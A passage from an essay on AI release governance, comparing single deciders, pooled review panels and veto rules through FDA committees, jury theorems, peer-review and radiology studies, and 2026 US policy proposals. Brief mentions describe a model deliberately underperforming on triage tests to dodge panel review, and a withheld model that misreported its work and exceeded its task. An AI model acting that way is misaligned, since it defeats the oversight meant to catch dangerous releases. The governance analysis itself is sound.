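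In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit, so that it could spend the money on other Alzheimer's drugs. That trial might have shown whether the committee or the FDA was right. But because the committee had voted in public, anyone could learn that the FDA had overruled its experts and demand an explanation. A similar disagreement over Astra could have stayed inside OpenAI.

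### The FDA's committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since relied less on its committees. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021, and the decline continued after that. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted only seven committee votes in 2025. The FDA went against three of them, approving two drugs that its advisers had opposed and rejecting one that they had supported. From 2020 to 2024, it went against 16% of votes. Seven votes are too few to prove that the FDA's attitude changed, since at the old rate there would still be about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements.

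The fall in meetings was at least partly deliberate. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings about individual drugs, which he thought were redundant and a lot of work for everyone. He later seemed to back away from the idea, and he resigned in November. No advisory committee met about a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. At the April meeting, the advisers voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for another.

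Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (Manalac, 2026), called the "emphasis on fiat decision-making" unwelcome. He argued that anyone who thinks the FDA got a drug wrong can often go back to a public record, which is frequently a committee transcript. Accountability, the usual argument for a single decision-maker, is here a reason to hold a public panel, because the panel shows critics what the decision-maker had heard before deciding. Critics need to know that as well as whom to blame.

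On 30 September the FDA (2026) again sought committee members, announcing a nationwide search and calling the committees a "cornerstone" of its process. Marty Makary, who had complained that the committees were expensive, slow and full of financial conflicts, had resigned as commissioner in May, and Kyle Diamantas was now acting commissioner. By 1 December the job had passed to Sara Brenner, also in an acting role (Gardner, 2026), and some analysts expected no permanent head before the end of President Trump's term. By April the drug centre had already gone through five heads in 16 months. Three people held the commissioner's post within a year, which makes it hard to hold one person responsible for a decision.

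### Advisers who already agree

A decision-maker who picks the advisers can pick ones who will say yes. In July 2026 an FDA committee considered whether to allow specialised pharmacies that mix medicines to order to make seven peptides. Wellness clinics promote these short chains of amino acids for healing and muscle growth. The agency's own scientists recommended against all seven. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the FDA, had called himself a "big fan" of peptides.

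Associated Press' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the committee, drawn mostly from universities, had voted against a series of such substances. This time Kennedy's office nominated eight new members, six of whom had sold peptide products. HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026) reports that the committee backed the first peptide, BPC-157, 8 to 6. All six sellers voted in favour, and without their votes the committee would have opposed it 6 to 2.

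The health department replied that every member had passed the same ethics review as any other FDA adviser. Associated Press' *FDA reviews peptide injections favored by RFK Jr. and wellness influencers* (2026) reported that the FDA had also added several academics without industry ties in the week of the meeting. The vote concerned a list of ingredients for pharmacies and wasn't a drug approval, so it is little evidence of how the FDA's other committees behave, but it does show how much the choice of members can matter. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

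The problem of agreeable advisers has at least a theoretical answer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), discussed below, concerns a different dispute.

Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, asked what kind of committee someone should set up when its members decide for themselves whether to gather information. The best committee has a single decisive voter who leans moderately towards one option, and other members who strongly favour the opposite option and supply the information. Strong opponents have a strong reason to look for facts that might change the decisive voter's mind. Applied to AI, the model implies that a chief executive who leans towards release and wants to make the right decision should choose advisers who are very hard to satisfy. A chief executive who only wants protection from blame may not choose such advisers.

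### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Senior staff in other teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the Financial Times attributed the change to streamlining before a public share sale.

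OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web published the same denial in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that different senior people now handle different subjects.

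TNW complained that no single team had the whole picture any more. If that is right, OpenAI risks the mistake in the earlier example, where three specialists each approve a risk of 0.4% and nobody adds them up. OpenAI's reply partly answers the complaint, because all the leaders it listed report to one person, Jain. But that doesn't guarantee that Jain weighs the combined risk before a launch or has the power to stop one.

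TNW also gave the case for dividing the work. A central risk team can become a place where warnings pile up unread, while specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner and can get them fixed. But they also work alongside the people trying to ship the product, which may make it harder for them to object. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, days after the reported reorganisation, and didn't say who had made that decision.

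## The case for pooling the judgments of a panel

A panel can be right more often than any of its members because competent people tend to make different mistakes. One reviewer may overlook a weak safeguard, and another may misread a biology test. The rest of the panel can outvote each of them if it gets both points right. A chief executive who decides alone has no such protection against mistakes.

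### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the jury theorem in 1785. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each has the same chance p of being right. If p is above 50% and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as more people vote.

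With n voters, the chance that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. The formula adds up the probability of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right.

The five reviewers in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. The chance is 41.0% for exactly four and 32.8% for all five, so the chance that at least three are right is about 94%.

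| Reviewers | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 7 | 97% | 71% | 29% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 27% |

A large part of the benefit of a panel is fewer false alarms. In the earlier example of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, a majority vote of five reviewers wrongly flags about 5 safe models, compared with 18 for a single reviewer. It also misses fewer dangerous models, 0.6 on average instead of 2. A flag from the majority is correct 64% of the time, compared with 31% for a single reviewer, so leaders have more reason to act on it.

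The condition that p is above 50% has to hold separately for dangerous models and safe ones. Suppose each reviewer flags 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, each reviewer is right 89.5% of the time. But a majority of five would catch only 32% of the dangerous models, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. A panel of people who are reluctant to flag models could therefore miss more of the dangerous ones, unless the company acts on fewer than three flags.

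Independence is harder to check. One badly designed test can mislead everyone who reads the results, and the other four votes then add nothing.

### Averaging numerical estimates

Reviewers may also have to estimate a quantity, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard will stop. Suppose the true figure is 90% and five reviewers guess 78%, 84%, 90%, 93% and 95%. Their guesses are off by 5.2 points on average, but the average guess is 88%, which is off by only 2 points because the high guesses cancel some of the error in the low ones.

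In general, if the reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Five reviewers cut it by 55%, and twenty cut it by 78%. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) cites the best-known example, Francis Galton's, in which many people's pooled guesses gave the weight of an ox almost perfectly.

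Averaging doesn't remove an error that every reviewer shares. If all five reviewers overrate the safeguard by 10 points, their average is also 10 points too high. Still, the average can't be further from the truth than the individual ratings are on average, whereas a majority vote can be wrong more often than the individual voters are, as the last column of the table shows.

Estimates of very small risks are awkward to average because one high estimate can account for nearly all of the result. If four reviewers put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 50.

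### Two committees, one paper

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice measured how much its reviewers differ. In 2014 they had two separate committees review the same random sample of about a tenth of the submitted papers. In 2021 they repeated the experiment with more papers, without telling the reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

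| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, about half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

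If each paper had one correct verdict, one committee was wrong each time the two disagreed, which happened on 203 papers. The committees' average error rate was therefore at least 11.5%. It could be much higher, since two committees can agree on the wrong verdict.

But not every disagreement was a mistake. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, they described the paper as borderline, able to go either way, in 48% of their answers. People also differ over how much novelty matters. A fixed limit on risk would remove some of this variation from a release review. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Reviewers of a safety case can miss a flaw in the same way.

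The experiment compared panels with other panels, so it does not prove that individual judgment is unreliable, although it is sometimes taken as proof. Each paper had several reviewers and a senior reviewer who weighed their opinions. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Even if all the reviewers advising a chief executive support a release, a different set might have unanimously opposed it.

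The results do suggest that a single reviewer would be even less consistent. Cortes and Lawrence corrected the 2014 scores for harsh and lenient reviewers and split the remaining variation into two parts. About half reflected a quality of the paper that all its reviewers saw, and half reflected opinions specific to one reviewer. Averaging scores reduces only the second half. By this estimate, the shared view of the paper accounts for 50% of the variation in one reviewer's scores, and for 75% of the variation in the average score of three reviewers, 83% with five and 90% with nine.

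On those figures, the average scores of two committees of three should have had a correlation of about 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement, but the measured correlation between real committees was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, making their opinions less independent than the calculation assumes. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, describes this problem at another conference, ICLR, where reviewers see one another's comments before they settle their scores. A statistical model then wrongly attributes their agreement to the paper's quality. Huang's simulation estimates that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of ICLR papers, but it somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against NeurIPS 2021.

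Averaging still helps under less favourable assumptions. If the members of each 2014 committee had scored independently, a correlation of 0.55 between committees would imply a correlation of only about 0.29 between two single reviewers. The gain from having three members would be smaller the more they influenced each other.

The 2021 reviewers could also mark a paper for ethics review, which is closer to raising a flag about a model. One set of committees marked 23 papers and the other marked 22, but only 3 papers were marked by both, compared with the 0.6 expected by chance. A single committee would therefore have missed almost half of the 42 papers marked in total. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about which papers to mark, so clearer criteria might do as much good as a second committee. Nobody established which of the 42 papers had ethical problems,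 so some of the marks may have been false alarms.

Agreement between reviewers is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers cite the most references. They also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited after seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers and a weak but real one among rejected papers, so the reviewers were better at spotting poor work than at identifying the best. That is mildly encouraging for release decisions, where the task is to spot a model that falls short, although citations are a crude measure of quality.

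The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS, especially when the models came from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The models may agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

### Pooled medical diagnoses

Medicine offers a better test because doctors can later find out who had cancer. Wolf and colleagues used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, each of whom had judged the scans alone. For each group size up to 15, a computer drew 2,500 random groups of radiologists and combined their verdicts. Groups caught more cancers than single radiologists and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. On average, a group also did better than its best member. The benefit levelled off at about nine members.

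The researchers could choose which aspect of accuracy to improve by adjusting how many votes it took to recall a woman. The first three rows of this table give their results, and the last row applies Condorcet's formula to the accuracy of their individual radiologists.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Five, set to catch more cancers | 86.1% | About 34% |
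| Five, set to recall fewer healthy women | About 76% | 22.6% |
| Majority of five, if errors were independent | 90.9% | 21.4% |

Five radiologists did clearly better than one, but not nearly as well as the theorem predicts. If their errors had been independent, a group of five would have gained on both counts at once, and by more than the real groups gained on either. Their errors weren't independent because some scans are harder to read than others, so a tumour that one radiologist misses is one the next is likely to miss too. A panel of AI reviewers is likely to fall short of the 94% figure by a similar amount.

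Researchers have found the same pattern with other images. *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, from innovations-report, describes a study in which 102 dermatologists and other medical professionals made 16,029 diagnoses of skin lesions. Their pooled verdicts were more accurate than their individual ones.

Pooling doctors' diagnoses works best when the doctors are about equally good. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) found that groups of similarly skilled doctors tended to beat their best member, but that the best member did better than the group when skills varied widely. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reported the same for spinal X-rays and MRI scans.

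Pooling is a borderline choice for the five reviewers in the earlier example, one of whom is right 90% of the time and the other four 70%. If all five have an equal vote and err independently, the majority is right 89% of the time, which is slightly worse than the best reviewer alone but much better than the 74% for one picked at random. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of the research, recommends giving reliable people more weight. In this example, following the best reviewer unless all four others disagree would raise accuracy to 92%.

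A company gains most from a panel when it can't tell who its best reviewer is, as is usual in AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, a press release on the 2016 study, concludes that accuracy should be a key criterion in choosing doctors for a group. A company could measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting flaws in old safety cases and counting how many each reviewer finds, though a reviewer good at finding planted flaws might still miss a new kind.

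Groups without specialists can also do well. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) pooled the ranked diagnoses that doctors and medical students had entered on an online platform. According to Harvard University, the study covered more than 2,000 people and 1,500 cases. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists beat single specialists on cases in the specialist's own field, which weakens the argument for leaving a biological risk entirely to one biologist. But the cases had known diagnoses, and the doctors could draw on years of similar patients, whereas a non-specialist judging a new form of attack has much less to go on.

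These doctors gave their opinions alone, and researchers combined them afterwards, so nobody could leave the work to a colleague, as members of a release panel might. A company that wants similar results would need each reviewer to write down a verdict and reasons before seeing anyone else's.

### When a second reviewer is worth the cost

In European breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram independently, whereas one reader is usual in the United States. When the two readers disagree, they may discuss the scan, or a third reader may decide. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier research in which double reading generally caught more cancers than single reading, and false alarms rose or fell depending on the rules for recalling patients.

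Using a third reader only for disputed scans saves work. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree in 68% of cases, and a third vote couldn't change the result in those. Calling in the third only for the other 32% gives the same 90% accuracy as a full panel of three, with an average of 2.3 reviews per case instead of 3. The drawback for a release decision is that the third reviewer, if called, might have found a flaw that would have changed the other two reviewers' minds.

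A Swedish trial called MASAI compared standard double reading with AI-supported screening, which needs fewer readings by radiologists (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the trial involved 105,934 women, and for about half of them software scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

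The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due. ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. In groups of about 53,000, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was meaningfully worse than standard double reading, and found that it was not. That test does not establish the headline claim of a 12% reduction.

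Screening also caught a larger share of cancers in the AI-supported group than with standard double reading, which caught 73.8%. epocrates reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Femtech Insider, relaying results highlighted by the software's maker, reports that the method had earlier cut the reading workload by 44%, from 2 readings per woman to about 1.1.

The trial supports the idea that a service can reserve second opinions for the riskiest cases without harm if it has a good way of finding them. It doesn't show that one reader is as good as two. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so a radiologist working "alone" had some help. The trial can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of removing the second reader.

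AI companies may not have a good way to tell risky releases from routine ones. Unlike a tumour on a mammogram, a model may deliberately underperform in the tests a company would use to sort them. The most deceptive model would then get a low score and go to a single reviewer rather than a panel.

Companies also have less need to limit the number of reviewers, because they make only a few major releases a year, whereas Swedish radiologists read scans for a whole population. In the running example, going from one reviewer to three prevents about 10 wrong decisions in 100. Going from three to five prevents another 5, and from seven to nine only 1 or 2. If a wrong decision could kill people or lose billions of dollars, a few extra weeks of expert time are worth spending even to prevent 1 or 2 wrong decisions in 100. The main constraint is that few people understand the evidence and don't work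 for the company. For a minor update to a model that a panel has already examined, one reviewer may be enough.

### Proposals for AI review panels

Buhl and colleagues sketch a review process in which one team in a company writes the safety case, a separate team reviews and approves it, and the leadership decides. The separation matters because people who wrote an argument are badly placed to notice what it leaves out. If an ethics board did the reviewing and its members all relied on the safety team's summary, they would tend to repeat that team's mistakes. If each member examined part of the raw evidence, the board would be closer to the conditions under which pooling works.

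*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. It covers conference papers that claim a frontier model is safe enough, but not the release itself. A confidential panel of five to seven people from academia, national AI safety institutes or independent testing organisations such as METR would examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Members would serve for three years and have to step aside if, for example, they had written a paper with one of the submission's authors in the past five years. Industry researchers could advise but not vote.

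The plan assigns reviewers by risk, much as the Swedish trial did. One expert can sign off on sensitive material that poses no serious hazard, such as a company's private set of harmless test questions. The full panel must examine anything that concerns weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception by the model or a threshold for large-scale risk. Basing the number of reviewers on a claim's subject is safer than basing it on a test score that the model could influence.

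Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, or about a working day for each member. The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro spent roughly 78 working days on it, more than ten times the panel's total. A day from each member is probably too little to review a whole release, though it may be enough to check a single claim in a paper.

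The plan has no voting rule and no procedure for what happens if a panel of six splits evenly. The panel publishes a statement of 200 to 500 words that lists its reservations and any members who stepped aside, but it doesn't have to report votes or dissents. Members sign by role, not by name, which protects them from pressure but loses the personal accountability that a single decision-maker would have.

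Vishwarupe and colleagues justify the panel by citing medical ethics boards and the secret review of military research, not by comparing panels with single reviewers. A lab could make that comparison by adapting the NeurIPS experiment. It would give the same set of old safety cases, with the same limit on risk, to two panels and to several people working alone. As at NeurIPS, the panels' average error rate would be at least half the rate at which they disagreed. The lab could calculate a minimum for the single reviewers in the same way, and it could calculate both without knowing which models were really dangerous.

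## The case for giving several parties the power to block

A five-member panel that votes by majority can release a model over the objections of two members. Some people think that is too easy and would require the consent of several independent parties, any of which could stop the release.

Supporters of giving several parties the power to block a release argue mainly that some harms are permanent. A company that delays a safe model by a month can still release it afterwards. A company can also withdraw a dangerous model that runs on its own servers, but that won't bring back anyone killed in an attack the model assisted. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't recall the copies.

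A second reason is distrust of the companies. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks that OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but that relying on any private company to make such decisions is negligent. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay. Even if OpenAI stays cautious, its competitors may not.

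### The unilateralist's curse

Labs that cared only about the public good would still release too many dangerous models if each could act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it only if it seems to do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but the harm still happens if one of them misjudges it and goes ahead. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

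In the paper's model, V is the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each party's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. A party wrongly approves a harmful step if its error is larger than −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). If N parties have independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

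If a step is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors in the parties' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single party would take the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party takes it is 58% with five parties and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and describe it as the reverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, and the outcome depends on the highest estimate when any one party can take the step.

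Competing labs are in a similar position when their models have similar abilities. If four labs hold back a dangerous capability but a fifth releases it, the public still gets it. The comparison is imperfect because each lab's model has its own faults. Labs that use the same tests also tend to make the same mistakes, so five of them may behave more like two or three independent parties. But the theoretical model leaves out commercial pressure, which makes every lab more eager to release. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor's release, so the most optimistic lab can influence what the others do.

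Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can share their evidence. They can be more skeptical of their own estimates, since a party about to act alone should ask why everyone else declined. They can also hold a binding majority vote, which in the paper's five-party example does almost as well as knowing the true value. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else.

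None of these remedies is a veto. The curse supports making one decision that binds every lab, which a single regulator could do. A veto rule creates the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic party decides. If a release has a true value of +1, the chance that at least one of five parties wrongly blocks it is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They add that some vetoes reflect a country's own interests more than its view of the common good. The same could be true of vetoes over AI releases.

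Another objection is that a lot of past progress seems to have come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and say it is "not at all clear" that their advice would have helped in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, overstates their admission by treating it as a concession that history is against them. Bostrom and colleagues' main example of a valuable lone act is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, and a rule about releasing models needn't stop anyone from leaking documents.

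### Vetoes in a competitive industry

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to organise people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

With two reviewers, the structures give different results only when the reviewers disagree. Which is better therefore depends on how many of the disputed models are dangerous, how much worse a bad release is than a false block, and how much reviewing costs. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) included the cost of reviewing when they worked out the best size for each structure and the best number of approvals for a committee to require. In the running example of 100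 models, 10 of them dangerous, the first reviewer approves 74. A hierarchy sends those 74 to the second reviewer, while a polyarchy sends only the 26 that the first rejected.

An AI lab that requires two approvals for a release is a small hierarchy, but the labs together form a polyarchy because any of them can put a capability on the market. Vetoes inside the labs can therefore offset the industry's bias toward release. The table applies the error model from the previous section to five labs with similar AI systems.

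| Chance that at least one of the five labs releases | One decider at each lab | Two at each lab, who must both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful capability (V = −1) | 58% | 12% |
| Beneficial capability (V = +1) | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Requiring a second approval prevents most of the harmful releases, and the public still almost always gets the beneficial ones from somebody. This is probably the best argument for vetoes, although it assumes that all ten people make independent errors.

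A veto rule is much less effective if only one lab adopts it. The chance that someone releases the harmful capability then falls only from 58% to 51%. The cautious lab turns down 29% of beneficial releases, compared with 16% at its competitors, and loses customers to them. A lab has little reason to accept this unless the others must do the same, so advocates of vetoes usually want an outside body to impose them.

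### Who outside the labs could stop a release

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It asks each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them too, and set up an independent board committee to see that any problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing. The auditor can't stop a release, and judges whether the company's controls work as intended, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe enough to release. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.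 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

California may go further. Its current law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from four experts that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, Jefferson Public Radio reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also set safety standards and, as Random Lengths News reports, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations aren't binding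 unless the legislature acts on them, and it doesn't return until 7 December.

Anthropic has drafted a bill and shown it to members of Congress. The bill would let the US Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The judge could suspend it only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the department.

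The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. This would be a real limit on the government, since US export controls had already forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July. *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the draft would let the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

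The House FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would give the power to block directly to the Secretary of Commerce. According to a summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order sooner. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". PolicyRisk reports that provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could face up to ten years in prison. The bill was still in committee in September, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing.

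| Arrangement | Who outside the lab could stop a model | On what standard | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | None for stopping a release; auditors check whether controls work | No |
| California recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company won't contain a dangerous system | Not yet law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | A draft |
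| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A bill in committee |

Under all four, a company could release a model without asking anyone outside. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes the FRONTIER Act for this, since the bill leaves the company to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. The group credits the bill with allowing the government to halt deployment afterwards. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that otherwise supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

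In a safety case, the developer has to show that a model is safe, but under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power the government has to show that it is dangerous, so the release goes ahead when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's draft makes a block harder still because the department and the judge must both agree to it, which in Sah and Stiglitz's terms is a hierarchy for blocking. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its work and more likely to go beyond its task. If the company had decided to release it, those faults alone might not have met either bill's standard for a block.

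A federal law would also leave out developers in other countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when a decision's effects cross borders, national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among countries, so that the most optimistic country decides.

### Whether extra checkers take less care

Adding checkers can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might produce less security. An extra guard could be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may do less when they expect others to do the work. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, agreed, arguing that many attempts to improve safety and security backfire.

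Every organisation that receives an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it. A lab's own staff may also pass a doubtful model because they expect the auditor to catch any problem, while the auditor assumes that the lab has already looked. Under a veto rule, reviewers have a strong temptation to rely on each other because one veto is enough to block a release. If two reviewers each catch 80% of dangerous models and make independent errors, a third reviewer's work affects the outcome for only the 4% that both miss.

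But reviewers would have to become much less careful before adding more of them did harm. Again assuming independent errors, three reviewers with vetoes stop more dangerous models than one careful reviewer as long as each catches at least 42% of them, about half the original rate. Bunn replied similarly to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn suggested further ways extra guards might backfire, such as by making existing guards feel less valued, and cited interviews as some evidence of such effects at American power plants after 2001. Bunn still thought that adding guards could bring a substantial benefit, and that these arguments showed only that the number of guards needs careful thought.

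Companies could also reduce shirking by giving each checker a different job, so that nobody can assume a colleague has done it.

### Blame for only one kind of mistake

Officials who review models have good reason to block too much, because they may have to explain to Congress why they let a dangerous model through but will probably never hear again about a safe one they blocked.

In the earlier example, the public would accept a risk of up to 0.5%, and a chief executive who thought only of the company would accept 5%. An official who feels the full harm of a disaster but only a tenth of the benefit of a release would block any model with a risk above 0.05%. A veto rule applies the stricter limit instead of averaging the two, so if the executive and the official must both consent, the public loses every model with a risk between 0.05% and 0.5%.

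Time limits are one way to reduce the harm from a mistaken block. If a provisional order lapses after 45 days, the government has to make its case again to get a longer one. But a final order under the FRONTIER Act is renewable, and an official who was afraid to allow the release the first time may be just as afraid at renewal. Requiring new evidence or a different person's approval for each renewal would help.

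Defenders of vetoes can also propose giving them to people who have less to fear from blame. Federal judges hold their posts for life, which counts in favour of Anthropic's draft, though they would have to rely on others to interpret the technical evidence.

AI companies usually pay the auditors who examine them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on an audit's results, but a lab could still hire a different auditor next time. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, and they want it to be able to revoke the licence of any auditor who isn't independent or competent enough.

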